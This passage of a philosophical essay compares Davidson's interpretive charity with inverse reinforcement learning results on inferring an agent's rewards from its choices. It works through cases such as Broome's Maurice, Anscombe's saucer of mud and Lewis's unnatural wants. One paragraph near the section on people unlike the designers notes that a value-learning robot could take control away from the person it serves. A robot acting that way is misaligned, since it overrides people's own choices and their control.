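At a sensitivity of zero the agent picks at random, and as the sensitivity rises it comes closer to always picking the better option.

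Suppose the stranger picks red berries (A) over blue ones (B) 88 per cent of the time. The odds are 88 to 12, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2. A reward gap of 2 at sensitivity 1 fits this, and so does a gap of 1 at sensitivity 2. The stranger could strongly prefer red berries and choose carelessly, or prefer them half as strongly and choose more carefully, and the data would be the same.

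Getting the sensitivity wrong is often harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that behaviour under this rule depends only on sensitivity multiplied by reward, so a wrong sensitivity rescales all the rewards by the same factor. The error becomes harmful when the sensitivity varies. If the stranger chooses between red and blue berries in daylight, and between red and yellow at dusk with half the sensitivity, an observer who assumes a constant sensitivity will underestimate the difference in reward between red and yellow by half.

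An occasional mistake can help the observer. A perfectly rational stranger would pick the red berries every time, whether they were slightly better or vastly better, so the observer could not learn the size of the gap from a simple choice. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a more systematic mistake that helps. A rational agent near a hole backs away from it whichever of two rewards is larger, but an optimistic agent takes the risk and goes for the larger one. The optimist's behaviour reveals more about what it wants, but only to an observer who knows it is optimistic.

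### Enjoying the walk or the destination

Even with a known sensitivity, one environment is not enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show why. An agent's choice between two actions reflects what each is worth immediately plus what it is worth to end up where each leads, and the policy reveals only the total. The observer can assign any value *v* she likes to being in each state, and there will be a reward function that fits:

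f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

In this formula λ is 1 divided by the sensitivity, π(a|s) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, γ is the discount factor and *T* gives the probability of reaching each next state *s*′. With *n* states and *k* actions there are *nk* rewards to find, but the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so *n* numbers remain free. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still starts from this limit on what a single environment reveals.

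In one example, the stranger can take a hill path to the hedge or a lane home, and takes the hill path 88 per cent of the time. If the sensitivity is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, either of two motives would explain this rate. The stranger may enjoy walking on the hill 2 units more than walking on the lane and not care where they end up. Or they may find both walks equally pleasant and value being at the hedge about 2.2 units more than being at home. If a landslide diverts the hill path so that both routes lead home, a stranger with the first motive will still choose the hill path 88 per cent of the time, but one with the second will choose it only 50 per cent of the time. A rate of 73 per cent after the landslide would mean that the stranger had both motives in about equal measure.

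Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough if they differ in the right way. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when *w* or *w̃* is the same in all states. The symbols with tildes belong to the second environment. In other words, any change the observer makes to her account of how much the stranger enjoys the walk and how much they value the destination, if it fits one environment, will fail to fit the other.

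| | Amin and Singh | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent chooses | Always takes an optimal action | Follows a softmax rule with a known sensitivity |
| What its rewards depend on | The state | The state and the action |
| Which environments the observer needs | Any she wants to design, in a number that grows with log(*d*/ε) for *d* states and accuracy ε | Two that are value-distinguishing |
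| What she still cannot determine | The scale and the zero point | The zero point |

In both cases the observer must know the agent's full policy and discount factor, both the observer and the agent must know how each environment works, and the rewards must stay the same across environments. The scale is unknown in Amin and Singh's result because a perfect chooser's behaviour doesn't contain a unit of measurement, whereas a known sensitivity provides one.

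Neither proof assumes that the observer shares any of the agent's ends. An observer who met the proofs' conditions could recover the rewards of an agent who liked nothing the observer liked. This counts against the claim that an interpreter who shares none of an agent's values could never find out what they are. But the observer must already know how the agent chooses. Davidson would see this as part of the common framework, since that framework includes norms of reasoning as well as values. That seems fair, but a framework of reasoning norms alone is much thinner than the one he argues for.

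### What Jeffrey's theory leaves open

Davidson accepted that Jeffrey's decision theory does not fully determine an agent's beliefs and desires, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed in the 1960s exactly how much it leaves open. Take any assignment of probabilities and desirabilities that fits an agent's preferences, with the desirability of a tautology set at 0, and choose a number *c*. These new assignments fit the same preferences:

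P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + c × des(X))

des′(X) = des(X) / (1 + c × des(X))

The only restriction is that 1 + *c* × des(*X*) must be positive for every sentence *X*. The table shows the formulas applied to the interpreter who hoped for ripe berries, with *c* = 0.2.

| Sentence | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| The berries will be ripe tomorrow | Probability 0.75, desirability 1 | Probability 0.9, desirability 0.83 |
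| The berries will not be ripe tomorrow | Probability 0.25, desirability −3 | Probability 0.1, desirability −7.5 |

The weighted desirabilities add up to 0 in both columns. Each sentence's probability times its desirability is the same as before, so "or" sentences also keep their places in the ranking. We therefore can't tell from her preferences whether she is 75 or 90 per cent sure that the berries will be ripe. If the best and worst things she can think of have desirabilities of 4 and −4, *c* can be anything between −0.25 and 0.25, and her confidence could be anywhere between about 56 and 94 per cent. Preferences determine a unique set of probabilities only for someone for whom things could be both better and worse without limit.

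An interpreter who cannot choose between these assignments still knows what the stranger prefers to what, and which news they would welcome. She loses some information about how confident they are and how much more they want one thing than another. Davidson's interpreter can therefore get a usable ranking of the stranger's values by assuming consistency, provided that the preferences she recorded are the stranger's real ones.

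### When the planner is unknown

An interpreter can infer an agent's preferences from its choices only by assuming that the agent chooses what it prefers, at least most of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is the rule, rational or not, that turns rewards into behaviour.

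| Planner | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|
| Rational, choosing what it prefers | A |
| Anti-rational, choosing the opposite of what it prefers | B |
| A fixed habit of picking A | Neither |

All three pairs fit the choice, and the same constructions work for any lifetime of choices. An observer can give each action the agent takes a reward of 1 and every alternative 0, and call the agent rational. She can reverse the signs and call it anti-rational. Or she can describe all of its behaviour as habit, which is compatible with any reward function.

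Observing an agent in new environments doesn't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever someone trying to help the agent does, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Whether simplicity can choose

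When many theories fit their data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. No pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because the pair generates it. Each of the three pairs in the table consists of a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions. They are therefore hardly more complex than the behaviour, which puts them among the simplest pairs that fit.

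Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex, because it has to specify the person's mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A reasonable account of these people would have to describe how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate people's goals from their errors, without success.

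A good reply to the conjecture is that the reasonable pair may be complex, but so is human behaviour. The shortest program that generates that behaviour might work by representing people's goals and how they pursue them. A planner consisting of one enormous habit would then have to include that program, making it slightly longer than the reasonable pair. Similarly, a physicist could replace the laws of nature with a single law listing everything that ever happens, but we don't usually conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to what those laws are.

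Armstrong and Mindermann can answer that the reasonable pair, unlike the behaviour, specifies how far each action falls short of what the person wants. If this information is hard to extract from the behaviour, a program that generates the pair needs to be longer. Nobody has shown how hard it is to extract, so the conjecture remains unproven.

The reply doesn't rule out the pair with both signs reversed. If a reasonable account of someone consists of the planner *p* and the reward *R*, then −*p* and −*R* predict the same behaviour, and the program needs only a couple of extra symbols. Which version is shorter may even depend on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding the largest number in a list or the smallest. So simplicity can't be why we are sure that people generally pursue what they want.

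A better reason is the connection between liking and seeking, which the interpreter relied on to read the stranger's face. If an agent saved up for A and found a new route to it when the old one was blocked, we would have no reason to say that it preferred B or was acting only out of habit.

This rules out the anti-rational planner and the fixed habit, but not the cases in between, which describe real people rather well. Armstrong and Mindermann note that an agent could follow a habit in some situations and pursue a reward in others, and that ruling out the extreme pairs would leave many such mixtures.

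### Unusual values or poor planning

Suppose the stranger eats so many berries in the evening that they are ill at night, and does this 88 per cent of the time when berries are available. The interpreter can explain this in at least two ways.

| | Pleasure of eating | How bad the illness is | Weight given to the illness when deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual values pursued well | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
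| Ordinary values pursued badly | 3 | −5 | 0.2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

On the first account, the stranger minds being ill much less than most people do, so eating the berries is a sensible choice. On the second, the stranger minds it as much as the interpreter would but gives too little weight to anything that happens later. Both accounts give a total of 2, so at sensitivity 1 both predict that the stranger will eat the berries 88 per cent of the time.

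Charity now gives the interpreter conflicting reasons. She has reason to prefer the first account because it makes the stranger more rational, and the second because it has the stranger wanting roughly what she wants. Davidson doesn't give a rule for weighing these reasons against each other, and the behaviour here fits both accounts equally well.

The interpreter can learn more by asking the stranger in the morning whether they would like a neighbour to lock the berries away for the evening. If the stranger discounts everything later in the day by the same factor of 0.2, eating the berries in the evening will seem a bad idea in the morning, at 0.2 × (3 − 5) = −0.4, and they will accept. A stranger who hardly minds being ill will refuse. This test works only because the interpreter has narrowed the possibilities down to two. A stranger could also accept because they enjoy the neighbour's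 company or like being thwarted.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can help too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob could beat her only with four tens, which he is very unlikely to have, but he is playing as if he has them. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. She is rational either way, yet the two reward functions are exact opposites. We could tell which she wanted if we could see whether her reasoning started from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided we could recognise which parts of it were about Bob. With a human Alice, we would normally look at what she did on other occasions, such as when she knew Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann think this relies on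 many assumptions about people.

They do not conclude that inferring values is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. Behaviour and simplicity can't explain this agreement, so they infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. These assumptions resemble Davidson's common framework, but observers share them with each other, not necessarily with the agent they are judging. This explains why two observers agree about the stranger with the berries, but both could still be wrong.

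### When the choice rule is wrong

Most methods assume that everyone follows the same choice rule. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied how far someone's actual behaviour can depart from the assumed rule before the inferred rewards go wrong. A wrong sensitivity in the softmax rule is tolerable, but few other errors are. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Skalse and Abate's first paper on the subject, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), as showing that a wrong model of behaviour almost always produces wrong rewards.

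Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), finds that even a very small error in the rule can lead to a very large error in the rewards. For example, suppose the stranger picks without looking 2 per cent of the time, and so takes the worse berries about 1 per cent of the time however much they prefer the others. An observer who doesn't know about these lapses will see the stranger choose the better berries 99 per cent of the time and calculate a reward gap of about 4.6 at sensitivity 1. She will get the same answer whether the real gap is 10 or 100, even though her rule is wrong about only one choice in a hundred.

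The observer may get no warning that the assumed rule is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that even then, the calculation produces a well-defined reward function, which may not be the agent's own.

Some errors shrink as the observer sees more choices. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward, and an observer who misjudges the agent's initial uncertainty. In simulations with four options and 2,000 rounds, the observer's errors were largest early on and generally declined, because the agent's experience gradually outweighed its initial beliefs. Using the wrong formula to convert the agent's choice frequencies into values caused separate errors.

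*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even earlier work that tried to model people's mistakes assumed the way they choose doesn't change. A newcomer to the district who picks sour berries in June may not have learned which bushes are sweet, but an observer who makes this assumption could conclude that the newcomer likes sour fruit.

Skalse and Abate returned to the subject in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They give necessary and sufficient conditions for an error in the choice rule to be tolerable, and conclude that outside very narrow domains we probably can't eliminate either the ambiguity or the errors. This limits what we can learn from behaviour with a fixed choice rule, but doesn't rule out methods that also learn the rule.

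### Learning people's mistakes

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Since behaviour alone can't separate the planner from the rewards, they considered two extra assumptions. Their program could start from a planner close to softmax and adjust it to fit the behaviour. Alternatively, it could learn the planner from the agent's behaviour on tasks with known rewards, then use that planner to infer the rewards in new tasks.

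These options correspond to the two sides of charity. Starting near softmax assumes that people are roughly rational but leaves their values open. Starting from tasks with known rewards assumes that we already know what people want in some cases, and uses those cases to find out what mistakes they make. If the stranger regularly gives too little weight to tomorrow in those tasks, we have some reason to think they do the same with the berries.

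The second option looks much like Davidson's view that we discover disagreement against a background of agreement, except that the observer doesn't have to share the known rewards. An experimenter who pays people for points can be fairly sure that they want points, even if she has no interest in points herself. She needs a way of knowing this that doesn't depend on the planner she is trying to learn, and she has to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when earning points as when eating berries.

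Recent work mostly follows one of these two routes. *Supervised Reward Inference* learns from examples that pair behaviour with the rewards behind it, and allows the behaviour to be suboptimal in any way. This removes the need to guess a choice rule, but someone has to supply the rewards in the examples. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) instead uses a model of attention to estimate people's biases from their behaviour.

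*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies people who overlook something when they show a robot how to do a task. The robot directs their attention to the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. It then assumes that people wanted the same thing throughout but were more reliable about those features after the prompt. This plausible assumption lets the robot attribute changes in their behaviour to greater care rather than different values. The researchers used simulated human feedback to choose the levels of reliability before and after the prompt, so these levels may not be right for real people.

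Each of these methods assumes something that behaviour can't establish, so none of them contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann. But they show that the assumption can be quite modest. An observer who knows roughly how someone makes mistakes, or knows what they want in a few cases, may be able to learn the rest without sharing their values.

### People unlike the designers

Designers of a system that learns values have to decide what counts as a mistake, and they are likely to base this on people they know. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Even within one culture, people given a well-known puzzle about risky choices disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing the arguments. Any division of someone's behaviour into goals and errors therefore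 partly reflects who made the division.

Suppose someone sends half of each month's wages to relatives and has no savings. A designer who thinks everyone wants a secure retirement may build a program that classifies this as a failure to plan ahead. The program would encourage the person to keep the money, and count it as a success if they did. A designer who assumes people always choose what is best for them would avoid this mistake but make others. If the same person took out an expensive loan because the contract was misleading, this designer's program would infer that they didn't mind paying high interest.

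More data will not necessarily correct either program, since each can account for whatever the person does. It would help to learn about mistakes from the people themselves, for example by seeing which choices they reverse once they understand the terms of a loan. This test is imperfect, because people's judgements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. But it is better evidence about them than what the designers would have done with the money.

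Mistaking unfamiliar values for irrationality does more harm if the program can act on its conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. A robot that had made the mistake about values would take control away from someone and use it for something they didn't want.

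## Limits on what an agent can intelligibly want

The interpreter has relied heavily on the assumption that the stranger is consistent. When the stranger's preferences seemed circular, she looked for another explanation. But she can always find one, and if she may use any explanation she likes, she learns nothing about what the stranger wants by assuming they are consistent. So she seems to need some view about what a person could sensibly care about.

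### Maurice stays at home

The philosopher John Broome set out the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a man called Maurice. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, Maurice goes to Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. Given a choice between home and Rome, he stays at home, because cities bore him. But given a choice between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. (Choosing Rome over the mountains seems to him cultured and not cowardly.)

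These preferences violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Yet Maurice doesn't seem confused. As Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains, decision theorists usually deal with cases like this by describing the outcomes more finely. For Maurice, staying at home after turning down Rome means a quiet weekend. Staying at home after turning down the mountains means a quiet weekend spent feeling like a coward. If we count these as two outcomes, his ranking is:

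home after turning down Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home after turning down mountaineering

"Home" now has a place at each end of the ranking, and the cycle has gone.

The pattern is common in ordinary life. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, repeats an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses between two desserts and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. Few people would call this guest irrational, because grabbing the larger of two apples is different from choosing an apple over an orange.

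Unfortunately, the same remedy also makes people who do seem irrational count as consistent. In Filipović's example, Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, we can call him consistent. This method doesn't depend on what the options are, so if we allow every split, no pattern of choices between pairs can violate transitivity.

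Broome concluded that we must restrict how outcomes are split, treating two as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice counts as such a difference if staying at home really would be cowardly, but having been offered alongside a Volkswagen does not. Someone therefore has to judge which differences it is reasonable to care about, and the rules of consistency don't determine which ones those are.

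This is awkward for followers of David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who hold only this view, from moderate ones, who add that some sets of preferences are irrational in combination. He argues that moderate Humeans can't keep their position. If they allow every way of splitting outcomes, their rules about combinations don't exclude anything that anyone could choose. To forbid some splits, they must hold that reason requires people to be indifferent between certain outcomes, which no Humean can accept.

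The judgement is sometimes hard to make. Filipović imagines a Maurice who isn't worried about cowardice. He would spend his weekend at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so if he had just refused to climb one. Asking whether feeling silly makes the weekend worse seems to be the same as asking whether he may reasonably count it as a different weekend. If we accept that feeling silly makes it different, it is hard to say why we should reject Herb's hatred.

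### Hurley on eligible distinctions

Susan Hurley had already used the same difficulty in *Natural Reasons* (1989) to argue that interpretation depends on shared values. She compared it with Wittgenstein's puzzle about following a rule. A pupil told to keep adding 2 reaches 1,000 and then writes 1,004 and 1,008. He may have made a mistake, or he may be correctly following a rule that says to add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that. If any rule is allowed, whatever he writes will be correct according to some rule. Similarly, whatever Maurice chooses will be consistent according to some list of outcomes. Hurley answered that only some distinctions are eligible to figure in an agent's preferences, and that values help to decide which.

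In a passage that Lillehammer quotes, Hurley says that these limits concern "pro tanto intelligibility, not correctness", meaning that they determine what could count as a consideration for someone, but not how much it should count. An interpreter can accept that Maurice's choice is between fear and cowardice without having any opinion about whether he should go climbing.

This makes Hurley's limit fairly easy to satisfy, and it leaves some doubt about how much the interpreter has to share. Suppose a guest refuses food passed with the left hand. An interpreter who has never cared which hand people use would at first treat this like Herb's dislike of Fiat. Once she learns that people in the guest's country keep the left hand for unclean tasks, she sees the refusal as a matter of cleanliness and respect. She still doesn't mind which hand people use, but her understanding probably depended on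 caring about cleanliness or respect in some form, or at least on knowing what it is like to care. A defender of Hurley would say that this is the shared value.

### What a Humean can say

James Dreier replied to Broome on the Humeans' behalf in 1996, pointing out that if Maurice's finer ranking is transitive, it commits him to further preferences. For example, he must prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering. Maurice could never face this choice, because if mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning it down too. But he can imagine a weekend at home without the cowardice and ask whether he would like it better than the mountains. If he wouldn't, his preferences are inconsistent, so transitivity still rules out some combinations of preferences.

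Filipović objects that Herb could pass the same test. He passes if he prefers Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen, and given his feelings about Fiat he probably does. Mamou objects that the test depends on knowing what the person cares about. He describes Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She loves Rome even more, but going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. In her case we have to split Rome rather than home, so Dreier's question about home and the mountains is the wrong one. An interpreter who knew only what Maurice and Mauricette chose would not know which question to ask each of them.

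Davidson's interpreter is slightly better off, because she works from preferences between sentences, which need not describe options that anyone could choose. Mamou considers how Jeffrey's decision theory would represent Maurice. In that theory, the desirability of staying at home is an average of its desirability with and without the cowardice, weighted by how likely each is. Mamou gives no figures, so this example assumes the following ones, and that Maurice thinks the two kinds of weekend at home are equally likely.

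| Sentence | Desirability for Maurice |
|---|---|
| I stay at home without being a coward | 6 |
| I go to Rome | 4 |
| I stay at home | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 |
| I go mountaineering | 2 |
| I stay at home and am a coward | 0 |

The plain sentence "I stay at home" has one place in this list, below Rome and above mountaineering, so Maurice's preferences between sentences contain no cycle. The cycle appears only in his choices, because by the time he chooses he knows which kind of weekend at home he would have. But the interpreter cannot yet translate the sentences. To connect the list with what she sees Maurice do, she has to work out which of the sentences about home he makes true by staying there. To do that, she needs to know that he cares about cowardice.

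Mamou defends the Humean differently, arguing that decision theory assumes the description of a choice already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't claim that the description with three outcomes and the one with four are both complete. Once he has settled on one, his preferences are either transitive or not, and some other theory is needed to determine which description was right. This may well answer the charge that decision theory is empty. But it doesn't help an interpreter, because she isn't given the complete description and most of her job is to find it.

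A more promising reply for the Humean is that the interpreter can choose between splits by how much each one predicts. One fixed ranking of ten options predicts the choice in all 45 possible pairs. With unlimited splitting, the interpreter may need a separate entry for every pair, and the list then predicts only what she has already put into it. Maurice's split is justified because his dislike of cowardice also leads her to expect that he will be happy to stay at home if he has sprained his ankle, and that he will find it hard to refuse a dare. Herb's feeling about Fiat and Volkswagen leads her to expect only that he will choose Volkswagen over Fiat.

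On this reply, the interpreter can favour Maurice's split without deciding whether cowardice is worth avoiding. The reply seems to answer Hurley's argument as far as shared values are concerned, but not to remove every limit, because the interpreter still assumes that people tend to care more about things like cowardice, which recur in many situations, than about things like being on offer next to a Volkswagen. She also can't use simplicity to tell whether someone is pursuing a want well or badly, as the pairs of planners and rewards showed. The argument from Maurice shows that she needs some restriction on what people want, but leaves open whether the restriction has to be about what is worth wanting.

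### A saucer of mud

G. E. M. Anscombe proposed in *Intention* (1957) that people cannot intelligibly want just anything. Her example is someone who says "I want a saucer of mud". A listener will ask what for. If the speaker doesn't want it for anything, the listener will try to find out what seems desirable about it, for instance whether the mud is a symbol of something or is somehow delightful. In Anscombe's view, a speaker who insists that there is nothing to say, and that they merely happen to want it, is talking nonsense.

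Anscombe's limit allows for very strange people. She argues that even "Evil be thou my good", spoken by Satan in *Paradise Lost*, can be intelligible. We can ask what is good about evil, and the answer might be that by choosing it he keeps his will free and refuses to submit. That is the right kind of answer, and an interpreter can follow it while being horrified by it. The interpreter must share with the speaker some sense of the ways in which a thing can appeal to someone.

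One weakness is that Anscombe requires people to *say* what appeals to them. The infants who preferred crackers to broccoli couldn't do this, yet they clearly wanted the crackers. Anscombe herself says in the same book that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. The requirement is more plausible for adults who can talk, but the interpreter at the hedge does not yet understand anything the stranger says.

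Davidson may not need a limit on individual wants. Lillehammer suggests that on Davidson's account someone could intelligibly want even the saucer of mud, provided that the rest of their attitudes are basically coherent and generally respond to the world as we take it to be. The want in Anscombe's story may be baffling because we know nothing else about the person.

### In the other person's place

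Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973) as an alternative to charity. An interpreter who follows it makes the pattern of relations among the other person's beliefs, desires and surroundings as similar as possible to her own. Grandy imagines Paul, who has just arrived at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, but that man isn't a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he is a philosopher. An interpreter who wanted to make Paul right would decide that he was talking about the man in the garden. Grandy thinks it is better to attribute a mistake we can explain than a true belief Paul has no way of having.

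Applied to wants, the principle allows the stranger to value things the interpreter doesn't, as long as the interpreter can see how someone in the stranger's circumstances would come to value them. The two must therefore share a way of responding to circumstances.

In *Common Values*, Field (1998) says he thinks we generally make sense of an odd want by tracing it back to a more general one that we share. He has no wish to climb mountains without ropes, because it would frighten him too much. But he understands wanting an exciting change from routine, and by imagining himself with less fear he can see why people do it. He argues that unless we assume people want roughly what we do, we can't even tell which of their beliefs matter. If Mary leaves her soup on the stove and drives off to buy a loaf of bread, we suppose that she wants to eat the bread. But she also believes that bread is spongy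 and beige, so without that assumption we couldn't rule out that she wants it to wipe the table or as an ornament to match the curtains.

Field is right that what we ourselves want from bread keeps these explanations from occurring to us. But he goes too far in saying that we could infer nothing at all without shared desires. If the shop had run out of bread and Mary came back with crackers, the sponge would be a much less likely explanation, whatever the interpreter thought of soup. Appealing to more general wants also has a drawback, because the more general a want is, the less it excludes. Nearly everyone likes pleasant activity, and an interpreter who is satisfied with that could explain the saucer of mud.

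In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asks how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his constraints is that we should represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, which Lewis admits means what we think he ought to believe and desire. But we have to make allowances for Karl's life. If he grew up with misleading evidence, or with different training from ours, we should attribute to him the beliefs and desires that we would probably have formed in that life. The interpreter and Karl therefore need to start out alike in how they learn and what they are disposed to value, but they may end up with very different beliefs and desires.

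This is less demanding than wanting the same things, but harder to check. An interpreter who finds that Karl loves something she hates can attribute it to his upbringing, and she will rarely know enough about either of their histories to tell whether she is wrong. It also helps her little with a creature that was never disposed to learn or value things as she was.

### Wants with an odd shape

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis added a limit on the content of beliefs and desires. He thought some properties are more natural than others, meaning roughly that the things sharing them really resemble each other. His example of an unnatural want is to have a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Even if such a want fits all of someone's behaviour so far, Lewis says we should presume that the person wants a long life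 unless we have good reason not to.

To use this limit, the interpreter needs to recognise which properties are natural, but she doesn't have to like the things that have them. Herb's "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" is a poor candidate for a basic want whether or not she approves of Fiat. So the 1983 limit supplies what the Humean's reply was missing without relying on any claim about what is worth wanting.

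In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis gives Anscombe's example of wanting a saucer of mud as a basic desire that would be unintelligible. Mud and saucers are ordinary things, so the problem isn't that the object of the desire is oddly defined. Lewis evidently thought that charity also involves some view about which ordinary things a person might want for their own sake.

### Reasonable as well as consistent

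J. Robert G. Williams makes that view central. In "Normative Reference Magnets" (2018) and *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), he argues that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that best rationalises what the agent is disposed to do, given their experience. On that interpretation, as far as possible, the agent's evidence supports their beliefs and they have good reason for their choices. This excludes interpretations that are consistent but bizarre, such as one on which the stranger has no interest in berries and only wants their hand to make exactly the movements it makes.

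The 2018 paper uses the idea to explain how people with very different moral opinions can be talking about the same thing. Suppose a community has a word for the actions its members blame people for, and they apply it to actions that we consider harmless. Williams argues that it is reasonable to blame people for doing wrong, but not merely for breaking whatever rules the community happens to have. The interpretation that makes the members most reasonable is therefore that their word means "wrong" and that they are mistaken about which actions are wrong.

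Williams's claim is about what makes an interpretation correct, so it holds even if nobody is interpreting. But an interpreter who uses it has to know what it is reasonable to want. If she is wrong about that, she will sometimes reject the correct interpretation in favour of another that fits the behaviour equally well. She can know that something is reasonable to want without wanting it herself, just as a person with no interest in music can see that it is worth listening to. So even on Williams's account, the interpreter needs good judgement about values more than the other person's tastes.

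### A tray of bottle tops

Two cases show where the limits differ. In the first, a woman collects bottle tops. She sorts them into trays, swaps duplicates and will walk across town for one she doesn't have. She doesn't plan to sell them, they don't remind her of anything, and she says she has no further reason for wanting them. In the second, an agent wants green things until 31 December and blue things from then on.

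| Limit | What the interpreter must share | Bottle tops | Green, then blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | A sense of the ways a thing can appeal to someone | Intelligible if having them appeals to the collector in some way | Intelligible if each colour appeals to the agent while it wants it |
| Grandy | A way of responding to circumstances | Intelligible, since people often take to collecting | Puzzling unless something happens on the date |
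| Lewis (1974) | Ways of learning and basic dispositions to value | Intelligible given a suitable upbringing | Intelligible only given a very unusual upbringing |
| Lewis (1983) | An ability to recognise natural properties | Intelligible | The interpreter should presume against it |
| Williams | Good judgement about what it is reasonable to want | Intelligible, but best explained by something worth enjoying | Unreasonable unless the date matters for some reason |

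The collector's desire is intelligible under all of the limits, though for different reasons. "No further reason" could mean only that the bottle tops aren't a means to anything else. Anscombe has no objection to that, since enjoying the sight of a tray filling up would be an answer to why the collector wants them. It could also mean that nothing about the tops appeals to her, that she gets no satisfaction from finding one, and that she would not mind losing them all. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man like this, who turns on every radio he finds switched off although he doesn't want to hear anything. The man has an odd tendency, but it is much less clear that he wants the radios on. Our collector is different, because she plans, bargains and goes out of her way, and she would be upset if someone threw out the trays.

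Davidson's objection to the question "What would I prefer if I were you?" also applies to the person who collects bottle tops. Grandy and Lewis avoid the objection by asking how someone might have come to be so keen on them. If the collector grew up above a pub, that would be enough to explain the interest.

Williams's limit creates a risk that the interpreter will replace the collector's stated value with one she finds easier to respect. Bottle tops have little value in themselves, but completing a set and keeping things in order are reasonable pleasures, so she may conclude that the collector really wants order and completeness. She needs to test this, for example by offering the collector a fine set of stamps with a few gaps in it. If the collector isn't interested, she should accept that the collector wants bottle tops, since Williams's best interpretation has to fit what the agent is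 disposed to do.

### Green until the end of December

Until 31 December, the other agent behaves much like one that wants green things. It fills a jar with green glass and ignores the blue. Like Wittgenstein's pupil before he reaches 1,000, it has done nothing to reveal the unusual rule. The interpreter might find a clue in how the agent prepares. If it already wants to have blue glass in January, it may put some aside in December while blue glass is cheap. If instead its tastes will change overnight, it has no reason to prepare, and might even try to prevent the change.

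A want of this shape can be ordinary. Some churches use green altar cloths in the weeks before Advent and change to blue when Advent begins. Someone who buys cloth for such a church wants green until a set date and blue afterwards. This is not puzzling, because it follows from a simpler want, to have the right colour for the season. Every limit in the table allows it, including Lewis's of 1983.

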